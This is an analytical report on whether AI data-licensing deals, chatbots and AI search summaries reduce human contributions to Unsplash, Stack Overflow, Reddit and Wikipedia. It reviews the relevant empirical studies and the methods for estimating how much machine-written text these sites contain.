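People in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid tier that started in October 2022. Unsplash+ pays contributors and bars customers from using their pictures for machine learning. This raw comparison doesn't show that people joined for protection from AI, because the two groups already differed. Busy photographers with well-regarded pictures have more to gain from a paid programme, and the payment may have attracted them more than the ban on AI training.

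#### Variety and novelty

Fewer new pictures would matter less if those still being added were just as useful. To check this, the researchers compared each new picture with the ones already on the site, using the keywords that photographers attach to their work. They trained a program to represent each keyword as a list of 100 numbers, with similar lists for words that people tend to use together. They then averaged the lists for each picture's keywords to give it a position, and used the distance between positions to measure how alike two pictures were.

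The study measured variety by a new picture's average similarity to all existing pictures, and novelty by how many near-matches it had among them. After the release, new pictures from photographers in the dataset were about 5% more similar to existing pictures than the comparison group's trend implied. They had 29% more near-matches under a loose definition of a match and 14% more under a strict one.

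Most of this came from a change in who was uploading. Photographers with more unusual subjects contributed a smaller share of the total, so a developer would find the new uploads narrower in range. Individual photographers changed only slightly on average. When the researchers compared each photographer's later pictures with the same person's earlier ones, average similarity rose by only about 2%, and the increase in near-matches was too small to distinguish from chance.

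The quality of the remaining uploads may also have fallen. Uploads of nature pictures declined by about 30%, but the number that Unsplash's editors later featured declined by about 70%. The second figure depends on the editors' taste as well as on the photographers.

These measures are rough because a keyword such as "lake" doesn't describe light or composition, and two photographers may tag identical scenes differently. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, gives newer figures for the effect over three years. Variety fell by about 4%, close to the earlier estimate, but repetition rose by only 2.5%.

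Peukert and colleagues also estimate how such changes would affect an AI system, and describe part of this as speculation. They estimate that the Lite release reduced the flow of new pictures to the whole site by 2%, and that 2% less data would make a model 1.4% to 2% less accurate. The accuracy estimate is based on studies of much smaller systems. Large language models improve slowly as their training data grows, and leaving out a random 2% of the data would make very little difference to one. Losing the only people who write about a subject could matter much more, but an average like this can't show that.

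#### How far the result carries over to the licensing deals

The Unsplash study is good evidence that people can hold back work when a platform gives it to AI developers, even if they have already agreed to almost any use of it. This is relevant to Stack Overflow, which defends its deals on the basis of the open licence its contributors accepted.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to other communities. Stock photographs are sold, and an image generator trained on nature pictures can compete directly with the person who took them. Hardly anyone earns money from Reddit comments, so a typical Reddit user has less to lose. Stack Overflow's experts are more like the photographers who were available for hire, since some use their answers to impress employers. Every picture in the dataset had also attracted an editor's attention, and people whose work has never had such attention may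 care less about how it is used.

Unsplash also gave its dataset away, so the study has no sale to compare with the free release. Contributors might resent a sale more because the company profits from their work, or they might tolerate it better if the money keeps the site running.

The share of contributors a deal covers may matter as much as money. The Lite dataset singled out 4% of the site's contributors, while the Reddit and Stack Overflow deals cover nearly everyone. Peukert and colleagues extrapolate that opening the whole of Unsplash to commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%, but this assumes that the other contributors would have behaved like the 4%, and they might not have. The Full dataset did include everyone, and photographers who were only in that one kept uploading to Unsplash and Instagram at similar relative rates. That dataset was for non-commercial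 research and hard to get, so it is not a fair test of a commercial deal either. The photographers' response does suggest that people don't object to every use of their work in AI research.

Gans's optimistic result could fail even if contributors reacted much less strongly than Unsplash's photographers, who cut their uploads by 34% in the first two years. In the worked example, the gain from AI disappears when u falls to 0.21, a drop that, without AI, would reduce human answers by about 20%. The example's numbers are invented, so this comparison is not a forecast for Stack Overflow.

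### When a platform adds an AI tool

Several other studies found that artists posted less after encountering AI, but most of them don't test the effect of licensing. On the art site DeviantArt, contributors published 22% less after the company introduced a feature that generates pictures on request, according to a 2024 study by Lin that Peukert and colleagues cite. Those artists suddenly had to compete with machine-made pictures on the same site. A data deal has no such immediate effect, because nothing on the site changes when the company signs.

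In March 2023 the Chinese art site Lofter launched a tool that generated profile pictures. Lofter said it had not trained the tool on its members' work, but withdrew it within days after an outcry. Two weeks earlier another Chinese art site, Graffiti Kingdom, had banned AI-generated pictures. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose compare the two sites in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* and find that activity fell on Lofter and rose on Graffiti Kingdom. General worry about AI that spring can't easily explain why activity on the two sites moved in opposite directions.

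The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, reports that the fall on Lofter was more than 15%. The fall lasted at least six months, long after the tool was gone, while the increase on Graffiti Kingdom faded after about two months. Only 7% of the complaints the researchers analysed were about how the tool worked. The rest were about broader worries, including that AI would replace artists, produce poor work and infringe copyright. Popular artists cut back more than others, as did those who also posted elsewhere.

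The researchers conclude that artists were reacting to what they inferred from the launch about the company's attitude to human work. If that is right, a data deal could have a similar effect, since contributors might infer that a platform selling their writing to a chatbot company no longer cares much whether people visit. The Lofter study doesn't test this, because its artists were afraid of being replaced and Lofter had told them their own pictures were not involved.

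In a third study, people contributed less because of competition, without any change in what the platform did with their work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) looks at Pixiv, a site for manga-style art, around the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who did not rely mainly on AI uploaded less after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same characters and style from one panel to the next, which was difficult to produce with image generators. Illustrators also lost some of their viewers' attention.

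Unsplash is the only one of these cases in which the event was the release of people's work for training, and the first two years after that release came before image generators were widely available.

### No study isolates the deals themselves

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that isolates the effect of the Reddit, Stack Overflow or Tumblr deals on how much people contribute. Claims that these deals drove contributors away, or that they did no harm, are therefore indirect inferences.

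*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It follows Stack Overflow members' discussions from April 2023 to July 2025, concentrating on their responses to four company announcements. Members disliked the data deals most. The OpenAI post scored −1,065 and the Google partnership post scored −459, compared with −216 for a post about building ChatGPT into the site.

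The researchers classified 81 of the 328 responses by subject. Reactions were 98% negative on credit for contributors and 99% negative on payment. In one widely supported comment, a person complained that members were "literally curating Google's data set for free". Moderators also reversed far more edits than usual around the time of the OpenAI announcement, which fits the reports of members defacing their answers.

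This is useful evidence of what committed members objected to, but weak evidence about the site as a whole. The 81 responses came from users with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9% of active users, and only from those who chose to comment on the announcements. Members who were indifferent and kept answering questions are missing. The reversed edits concern old answers, so they don't show whether people wrote fewer new ones. Scholtz and colleagues also discuss a "mass exit" of contributors, but they say they can't draw causal conclusions, and the site was losing people to chatbots at the same time.

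Other recent research covers the relevant platforms but studies the effects of ChatGPT's release. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* groups Stack Overflow users by what they did before ChatGPT and examines how each group's behavior changed after its release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tests whether people stopped bringing their questions to Reddit. Neither paper separates out the effect of a licensing contract. *Good Question!* reviews the literature on AI and the survival of such communities, and its evidence on what happens after a platform hands over members' work is the Unsplash study.

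*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* comes closer in time, with Reddit data from January 2024 to July 2025. Both of Reddit's big contracts began during or just before that period. But the paper compares ordinary forums with adult forums, and both are on Reddit. If the deals made everybody on Reddit write 5% less, the drop would cancel out in the comparison. Removing site-wide changes in this way helps isolate the effect of AI search, but it also means the study can't measure a site-wide effect of the deals.

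The main obstacle to measuring whether licensing reduces contributions is the lack of a comparable group whose work was not licensed. Unsplash left some photographers out of its dataset by accident, but Reddit and Stack Overflow have no obvious group that their deals passed over. Some Tumblr users opted out, but they objected most and would probably have behaved differently whatever Automattic had done with their posts.

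Timing can partly separate the effect of a licensing deal from other causes. Stack Overflow announced its OpenAI deal on 6 May 2024. A week later, OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4o, to free users of ChatGPT, and Google launched AI Overviews the day after that. A researcher could compare answers from the first and second weeks of May, but would have only a few days of data before these launches could also explain a change. The comparison is harder for Reddit, which announced its OpenAI deal two days after AI Overviews launched.

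A short window around the deal would catch an immediate reaction but miss people who gradually stopped contributing over the following months. Stack Overflow's public records allow a more precise comparison than a count of all posts. Members who took part in discussions about the company's policies almost certainly heard about the deal, while many occasional contributors did not. If the deal discouraged people from contributing, the first group should have cut back more than equally active members who never visited those discussions. The model also predicts that experts' answers to difficult questions would decline first. Chatbots mostly replace answers to easy questions, so a sudden fall in answers to difficult ones from experts would point to the deal.

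## What chatbots and AI search do to the same communities

Many programmers stopped posting on Stack Overflow because they could get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds, not because of the site's licensing deals. When a question isn't posted, the community loses both the question and its public answer, even if its experts are as willing to help as before.

Someone who finds a good enough AI summary on Google's results page has little reason to open the thread listed below it, and a thread with fewer readers has fewer people who might reply.

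A licensing deal can strengthen both effects. Training on Stack Overflow's answers helps a chatbot replace the site, and showing a community's posts in AI replies gives people less reason to visit, although a link in the reply can also bring readers in.

Chatbots and AI search do not depend on licensing deals. ChatGPT could write code in 2022, well before OpenAI signed a deal with Stack Overflow, and Google's AI Overviews summarise many sites that have no contract with Google.

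### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's effect comes from a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because the first version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Newcomers and veterans both posted less. Votes on new posts showed no marked change in quality, which suggests that ChatGPT was not replacing only bad questions, since that should have raised the average score.

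In a 2024 paper, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but no comparable decline in Reddit's programming forums. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. People visit those forums partly to compare jobs or complain about a new framework, and chatbots are a poor substitute for that. The data end in March 2023, so neither the Reddit blackout nor any licensing deal could have affected the result. The 2026 paper *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* reached the conclusion stated in its title.

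Burtch, Lee and Chen found that the decline on Stack Overflow was mostly among newer users, while del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found it at every level of experience. The difference may come partly from how they defined experience, since a person can have an old account and very few posts.

Both studies cover only the start of a much longer fall. Stack Exchange's public database shows more than 100,000 new questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, roughly 40,000 in December 2023 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, though the exact counts change as the site deletes old questions. The 25% estimate is therefore badly out of date as a description of the site. It is still the better guide to ChatGPT's own effect, because the comparison is harder to make now that Chinese programmers have good chatbots of their own and chatbots have become very good at mathematics.

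#### Who still asks and answers

A total can't show whether the losses came from people who ask questions or people who answer them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at the universities of Michigan and Arizona, examines the two groups separately, using 1.8 million questions and 2.5 million answers from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. It classifies people with at least ten posts before the release as "consumers" if at least 80% of those posts were questions, and as "producers" if at least 80% were answers. About 95% of users had fewer than ten posts and belonged to neither group.

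When ChatGPT appeared, consumers asked fewer questions, and their answers rose by about 0.18 per person, from 1.1. Producers asked about as many questions as before, but their answers fell by about 0.22 per person, from 3.8, and kept falling.

The researchers conclude that consumers moved from asking towards answering, but fewer consumers answered at all, which is discouraging for anyone who wants new training data. The number who answered at least one question fell from 7,308 in the year before ChatGPT's release to 3,413 in the year after, and only 611 of those 3,413 had not answered before. The average rose largely because people who rarely answered had stopped altogether. If the subgroup averages are totals for the year, consumers wrote about 43% fewer answers after the release than before it.

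Some of these users would have left anyway. The study follows people chosen because they were active before ChatGPT, and any group chosen that way shrinks as its members finish projects or change jobs. The study also has no comparison site, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

The results on quality are mixed. The share of answers that askers accepted fell by about 2 percentage points for consumers and rose by about 2 for producers. The consumers' share may have fallen because they were copying chatbots' mistakes, since their answers became more like ChatGPT's. However, acceptance is one asker's decision, and that person can accept a wrong answer.

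Producers also asked about newer subjects than consumers did. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of producers' questions carried a tag that had not existed before it, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. The researchers write that producers "increasingly" asked about such topics, but this measure can't show an increase because nobody could have used those tags in the earlier period. It does suggest that a developer looking for material its model hasn't seen would lose more when a producer leaves than when a consumer does.

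The data end in November 2023, three months before Stack Overflow announced its first AI licensing deal, so the deals can't have caused any of these changes.

### Reddit comments after AI Overviews

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, by Peibo Zhang, Ruomeng Cui and Dennis Zhang, found that AI search may have increased discussion on Reddit. The study uses adult forums as a comparison group because Google lets ordinary search results link to them but bars AI Overviews from citing them.

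The researchers counted daily comments in 70,683 ordinary forums and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They set the start of the effect at 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews from the United States to six more countries.

| Comments per forum per day | Before 15 August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary forums | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult forums | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
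| Difference between the changes | | | +12.6 |

The difference of 12.6 comments is 12.0% of the ordinary forums' earlier average. The number of commenters rose by 12.4% on the same basis, so the extra comments came from more people commenting rather than from regulars writing more.

Comments increased on forums of every size. They rose about 10% in the quarter of forums with the most subscribers and 56% in the second-smallest quarter, though that was only about six more comments a day. The researchers suggest that AI Overviews led people to small forums they would not otherwise have found.

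The study found 12 per cent more comments but no clear effect on new posts. This matters for training data because a post can open a new subject, while a comment adds to an existing one. The extra comments could mean better answers, or more people agreeing with the first answer.

#### Are adult forums a fair comparison?

Adult forums have the same site, software and owner as ordinary Reddit forums, which is a large advantage over comparing Reddit with another site. The two groups also share very few users. Earlier research cited by Zhang, Cui and Zhang found that about 98% of the people who post in adult forums do not appear in ordinary ones. An ordinary forum is therefore unlikely to distort the comparison by drawing commenters away from an adult one. But the two groups may also respond to different events.

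Politics is the obvious example. The period after August 2024 included a US presidential election and the first six months of a new administration, which people discuss far more in ordinary forums. Comments in those forums peaked in February 2025. Leaving out that month only reduces the estimate to 11.2%, but the data still include the election and the rest of the administration's first six months. The gains in small forums are some evidence against this explanation, since most small forums are presumably not about politics.

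The table shows that more than a quarter of the estimated effect comes from the fall in comments in adult forums, so the estimate depends on why they fell. If the causes were specific to adult forums, the fall should be excluded, and the effect would be 9.2 comments, or 8.7%. If the fall was part of a decline across Reddit that would have reduced comments in every forum by the same percentage, ordinary forums would have dropped to about 94 comments a day without AI Overviews, and the effect would be about 22%. The published estimate of 12% is between the two.

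The researchers considered whether new age-verification laws in American states had driven people away from the adult forums. They argue that the laws don't apply to Reddit, because the laws cover only sites where more than about a third of the material is sexual. People who lost access to pornography sites may even have moved to Reddit, which would make the estimate too low.

#### Which date?

AI Overviews launched in the United States on 14 May 2024, three months before the date the researchers chose. With the May date, the estimate is 10.1% for comments and 10.5% for commenters, so the choice of date affects the size of the result but not its direction.

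The monthly figures are harder to match to either date. The gap between ordinary and adult forums was significantly wider in July 2024 than in May or June, which is late for the American launch and too early for the international one. The researchers interpret this as a gradual effect of the American launch, but July was also the month when a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race.

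The August date is also a problem because Google began a major update of its search rankings that day. The researchers found no effect from an earlier update in March 2024, but the August update may have affected Reddit differently.

Two other changes may have brought people to ordinary forums in those months. Reddit was translating its pages automatically. By late 2025 it offered translation in 30 languages and called it a major source of new visitors outside the United States, according to *RDDT Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). ChatGPT gained a search feature in October 2024 that could draw on Reddit posts under OpenAI's contract. If the feature's links sent people to Reddit, the study attributed a benefit of the licensing deal to Google's summaries.

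The researchers also calculated how much ordinary and adult forums could have diverged for reasons other than AI Overviews before the results lost statistical significance. The result for comments stays significant only if that divergence was at most 30% of the largest one before the launch. For commenters, the limit is 50%. Both margins are thin, so the study is decent evidence that AI Overviews did not reduce discussion on Reddit in their first year, but weaker evidence that they increased it by 12%.

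#### A small test of the Google deal

Zhang, Cui and Zhang also compared the 30 days before and after the Reddit–Google deal was announced on 22 February 2024, to check whether the announcement could have distorted their results. Ordinary forums fell by 0.14 comments a day relative to adult forums, with a margin of error of about 2. An immediate relative change of much more than 2% is therefore unlikely.

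Like the main comparison, this check would miss a reaction that was equally strong in both groups. But it is evidence against a large, sudden withdrawal specifically by people in ordinary forums, whose posts Google was more likely to display.

### Facts, experiences and AI Mode

Zhang, Cui and Zhang expected AI Overviews to help forums about experience more than forums about facts, because people can learn the capital of France from a summary, but someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may want to read several people's accounts and ask them questions.

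Google's Gemini model classified nearly all the forums from their names and descriptions. A forum counted as fact-based if a visitor could get most of its value by reading the posts without the discussion, and 57% met that test. The experience-based forums gained 17.6 comments a day and the fact-based ones 7.7. These figures are counts, not percentages, so some of the difference may exist only because experience-based forums are busier.

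Most of the advantage then disappeared. On 21 August 2025 Google released AI Mode around the world. AI Mode lets people hold a conversation with the search engine, so someone who wonders about rents in Paris after reading the first answer can ask there instead of on Reddit. The researchers extended their data to December 2025 and re-estimated the effects:

| Gain over adult forums, per forum per day | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
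|---|---:|---:|
| Comments, experience-based forums | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| Comments, fact-based forums | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Commenters, experience-based forums | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Commenters, fact-based forums | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Experience-based forums lost all of their advantage in comments and 59% of their advantage in commenters. The figures after AI Mode are averages over about four months, during which the effect shrank. By November 2025, the gain for ordinary forums as a whole was indistinguishable from zero, so the 12% increase did not last through the end of the year.

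AI Mode is a plausible cause, since the effect held steady from April to July 2025 and began to fall after the worldwide release. But Americans started to get AI Mode in May 2025 with no visible change in the effect through July, perhaps because few of them used it at first. Rival chatbots were also improving that autumn, and a better ChatGPT could have kept the same people away from Reddit.

### Wikipedia lost fewer visits than first reported

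Zhang, Cui and Zhang contrast their result with an estimate that AI Overviews cut visits to English Wikipedia by about 15%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reported that figure in the February 2026 version of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* and revised it to about 5% in October.

The first version compared English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and measured the change in the number of daily views. English articles had far more views to lose, averaging 1,458 a day against 117 for Hindi ones. If both had lost a tenth of their readers, the method would have shown a large extra loss for English. The percentages look quite different:

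| Language edition | Views per article per day before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |

English Wikipedia lost a smaller share of its views than the Hindi and Indonesian editions, which did not have AI Overviews, the presumed cause of the English edition's decline.

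The revised version compares percentage changes, counts only visits from search engines, and uses German and French articles instead. It estimates that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. A comparison with Japanese gives 16.5%, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat as weaker evidence because it covers a shorter period and a very different audience. About 5% is the better estimate, but the result evidently depends on the comparison language.

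They suggest that Reddit may have done better because AI Overviews have cited it heavily since its deal with Google. If so, the deal gave Reddit some publicity as well as money. But Wikipedia lost visits even though AI Overviews also cite it very often, so frequent citation is not enough. The kind of content is probably more important, since a summary can replace an encyclopaedia article much more easily than it can replace an argument.

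#### Why one study finds 5% and another 40%

The best evidence on individual searches comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment in which people used a browser extension that either left AI Overviews in place or hid them. According to PPC Land, 1,065 people took part, all using Chrome on desktop computers. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% (38% in an earlier version of the paper). Searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%, while people searched about as often as before (Agarwal, 2026, seminar abstract).

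This estimate and the one for Wikipedia are more compatible than they look. The 39.8% applies only to searches that show an AI Overview. In outside audits, about 18% of Google searches showed one, so the loss across all searches would be about 7%. The loss for English Wikipedia should be somewhat smaller, because many of its readers live in countries that got the feature later. This calculation assumes that searches with an AI Overview would otherwise have led to as many clicks as other searches, which is only roughly right.

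Neither study measured how much people write. The University of Michigan and Arizona researchers cite earlier work on Wikipedia in which views and edits both fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write. Wikipedia can therefore lose editors when it loses readers, though that work concerned chatbots rather than search summaries.

### Reddit's search visitors in 2026

Reddit's search traffic held up fairly well in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Reddit (2026) was describing it to investors as "choppy", and it fell sharply in the third quarter. In October, weekly visits from search engines shrank by more than a million each week on average, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026), so by the end of the month Reddit was probably getting at least 4 million fewer search visits a week than at the start.

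Most of the losses were among people who visited the website without an account. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that some losses also affected logged-in and app users, although both groups still grew over the quarter. Between the second and third quarters, daily users fell by 5% in the United States and rose by 3% elsewhere.

Huffman's leading explanation was AI Overviews and AI Mode. He said that AI Mode "does not drive traffic" to Reddit or, as far as he knew, to anyone else. He also said Google had lowered the ranking of machine-translated pages, which would mainly affect visitors outside the United States. Reddit did not say how much each had contributed. The steeper fall in American users fits the AI explanation better, since the change to translated pages should matter least in the United States.

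Huffman has a commercial reason to blame Google while Reddit and Google are negotiating. Google was still saying in August that clicks to websites were stable, as Kanchwala reported in *AI Overviews Hurting The Web Ecosystem* (2026). Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports Huffman's general claim that summaries reduce clicks to websites, but it doesn't show Reddit's share of the losses.

#### How comments can rise while visits fall

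The simplest explanation is that the gains in Reddit comments and the fall in search visits happened at different times. The study of Reddit comments found gains between August 2024 and July 2025, but they had disappeared by November 2025. Search visits fell steeply almost a year after that. The study did not measure visits, so AI Overviews may have increased both comments and visits at first.

Comments could also rise in the same month that visits fell, because most visitors never write anything. Suppose 1,000 people search for advice on moving to Paris. Without a summary, 500 of them open a Reddit thread and 1% of those comment, which gives five comments. With a summary, 300 open the thread, a 40% drop. The 200 who no longer visit wanted a quick fact and would rarely have commented. The 300 who still visit want the discussion, and if 2% of them comment, the thread gets six comments, 20%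 more than before.

These numbers are invented to illustrate what to look for. A platform can lose many readers without losing much writing if the people who leave came for facts. It is more likely to lose writing too when a conversational search engine also satisfies people who wanted a discussion. Fewer search visits today may also mean fewer new contributors in 2028.

### How much of the change needs a deal to explain it?

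Chatbots and Stack Overflow's older problems explain most of the decline in questions on the site. Monthly questions fell from more than 100,000 to about 40,000 before the company announced any AI licensing deal. This drop accounts for more than 60% of the total decline up to December 2025.

The later fall, from 40,000 questions a month to fewer than 4,000, was smaller in number but larger in proportion, at about 90%. It happened while the deals were in force, so the timing doesn't rule them out as a cause, but their effect would have to be implausibly large to account for much of it. Unsplash's photographers reacted to the release of their pictures with a cut of about 37%. If Stack Overflow's users had reacted as strongly to the deals, they would still have asked about 25,000 questions a month. Better chatbots and coding assistants are the obvious candidates to explain the rest of the fall.

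Question counts are also a poor measure of protest, because people ask when they need help and refusing to ask would mostly hurt them. Someone who resents the deal is more likely to stop answering, so a sudden fall in experts' answers to hard questions, the sign suggested by Gans's model, would be better evidence.

The overall volume of writing on Reddit has not fallen. The billion posts and comments that Huffman reported for the second quarter of 2026 work out to about 11 million a day, compared with 7.5 million comments a day in 2023. The newer figure is rounded, includes posts, and contains an unknown share of machine-written text, so human writing has grown by less than the difference between the two figures. The deals may have discouraged some contributors, but if so, other people have more than replaced them in number.

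## Machine-written and planted posts in licensed communities

The number of posts on Reddit has held up, but that helps the AI developers who license them only if people are writing them. Developers can generate chatbot text themselves for almost nothing. They pay Reddit or Stack Overflow for posts based on first-hand experience, such as sleeping in a particular tent or fixing a particular bug.

Some posts lose that value because members paste in a chatbot's output, perhaps to answer faster, collect votes or tidy up their English. Others never had it, because outsiders planted them on a site they know AI systems read and cite. The two problems overlap when a marketing firm uses a chatbot to write planted posts. But a marketer can write a fake recommendation by hand, and a member who has a chatbot correct her grammar may be describing a real experience. Software that detects machine-written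 text is therefore not much help in judging whether a post was made in good faith.

### How researchers estimate the amount of machine-written text

People rarely label chatbot text in forums, so researchers have to infer how much there is. They mainly use detectors, programs that score how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, uses a small language model to measure how predictable each word is, because chatbots tend to use more predictable words than people do. Other detectors, such as Pangram, learn to distinguish human from machine writing using labelled examples.

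Detectors miss some machine text and flag some human text. False alarms matter most where machine text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and a forum has 1,000 machine-written posts among 100,000. The detector flags 800 of the machine-written posts and 1,980 of the human ones, so people wrote 71% of the posts it flags.

Researchers can correct a total for these errors if they know how common they are. Let q be the share of posts the detector flags, s the share of machine-written posts it catches, f the share of human posts it wrongly flags, and p the true share of machine-written posts. Then:

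q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 2.78%, and the formula gives the correct answer of 1%. Text from before late 2022 gives a good estimate of f because people wrote nearly all of it. Estimating s is harder because it depends on the model people used and how much they edited its output. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site.

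In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two of the best commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts and Wikipedia pages. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

Short comments are much harder to classify than posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* tests Fast-DetectGPT on text from four models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on posts. On comments it scored 0.79 for GPT-4o but only 0.55 to 0.66 for the other three models, so it would miss much of the machine-written text that people paste into replies.

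Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, but it is a reason not to suspend someone on a detector's score alone.

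Another method is to count marker words, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", that chatbots use more often than people do. A rise in these words can reveal a change across a large collection, but it can't show whether a chatbot wrote a particular post. It can also mislead, because people pick up words from the chatbots they read, and newer models may stop overusing them. Marker words also can't separate an invented text from a polished one. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share of papers with such signs at 89% by the end of 2025, but many of them presumably report real experiments by people who had help with their prose.

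Both methods use text from before ChatGPT as a baseline, but human writing can change for other reasons. In the Reddit study, the average detector score fell between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in every group of forums. Taken literally, this would mean Reddit posts had become less machine-like, which is hard to believe. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in informational forums with the change in hobby forums.

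### Marker words on Stack Exchange

*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026), a study from November, applies the marker-word method to 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites from January 2019 to March 2024. It leaves out Stack Overflow, which is so large that it would have dominated the averages.

Liu used a fixed list of 56 marker words from earlier research, mostly on scientific writing. To allow for ordinary changes in language, Liu also drew up 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common. From the second quarter of 2023, the marker words were about 14% more frequent than their earlier trend implied. The largest rise among the comparison lists was about 7%. "Ensure" contributed a lot, but the marker list still rose 10% without it. "Delve", probably the most famous chatbot word, did not rise.

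The 14% is the relative rise in answers containing a marker word, not the share of answers that a machine wrote. Only 5.6% of answers contained any of the words before ChatGPT, so the increase was about 0.8 percentage points. If machine-written answers were five times as likely as human ones to contain a marker word, machines would have written about 3.5% of answers to produce that rise. If they were only twice as likely, machines would have written 14%. Liu did not observe who used a chatbot and does not estimate the machine-written share.

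The rise was concentrated on sites where people seldom edited answers. Liu ranked sites by the share of answers edited within 30 days, using answers from before ChatGPT's release. Marker words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words on the least edited third of sites, which included small product and technology sites such as Magento and Monero. They did not change on the most edited third, which included Skeptics and Role-playing Games.

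Liu's evidence is against the idea that other members produced the pattern by cleaning up machine text. The pattern also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, and it varied with how often authors revised their own work. People who keep returning to an answer may have less use for a chatbot, or members of the little-edited sites may want a quick fix and not mind who wrote it. Liu found the link while comparing 15 characteristics of the sites, not by testing a prediction, so it needs confirmation elsewhere, although it held up when the study split the sites into random halves.

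#### What deletion hides

Stack Exchange omits deleted answers from its public files, and suspected chatbot text was grounds for deletion on many sites. A site could therefore look free of machine text either because nobody posted any or because moderators removed it.

Liu compared copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that 4,663 answers had disappeared, including 1,867 written after ChatGPT's release. On sites with a lot of programming, the newer answers that were deleted used marker words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed. Moderators were probably catching some machine-written text, but these deletions were too few to affect the results.

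The comparison can't show what moderators removed before September 2023, including the first rush of ChatGPT answers. Gaps in the numbering of posts give a rough indication of how many were removed. They don't suggest that the heavily edited sites had deleted more, but they don't rule it out.

Deletion hides the problem from researchers but helps buyers who take bulk copies, since a later copy lacks the deleted answers too.

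### Estimates for Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit and Wikipedia appear to contain less machine-written text than the web as a whole, but the available estimates measure different things. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used Fast-DetectGPT to look for machine-written comments in 51 popular Reddit forums. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff) compared new Wikipedia pages from 2024 with pages from before GPT-3.5. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, from the non-profit Wiki Education, covers new articles from the university courses it supports.

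| Content | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Reddit comments, 2022–24 (La Cava and colleagues) | Highest monthly share flagged in any of the 51 forums | 8.5% |
| Reddit posts, 2021–22 to 2024–25 (*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*) | Extra rise in informational forums over hobby forums | 2–3 points |
| New English Wikipedia articles, 2024 (Brooks and colleagues) | Share flagged | Over 5% |
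| New Wikipedia articles from courses, since 2022 (Wiki Education) | Share flagged | 5.8% |
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for errors | About 24% |

The Reddit comment figure is a peak in one forum, and most months were far lower. The highest monthly figure in r/politics was 1.3%. La Cava and colleagues deliberately used a strict method, counting a comment only if the detector was at least 99% confident. They also excluded comments of fewer than 250 tokens, about three quarters of the total. Lowering the confidence threshold to 95% doubled the estimate.

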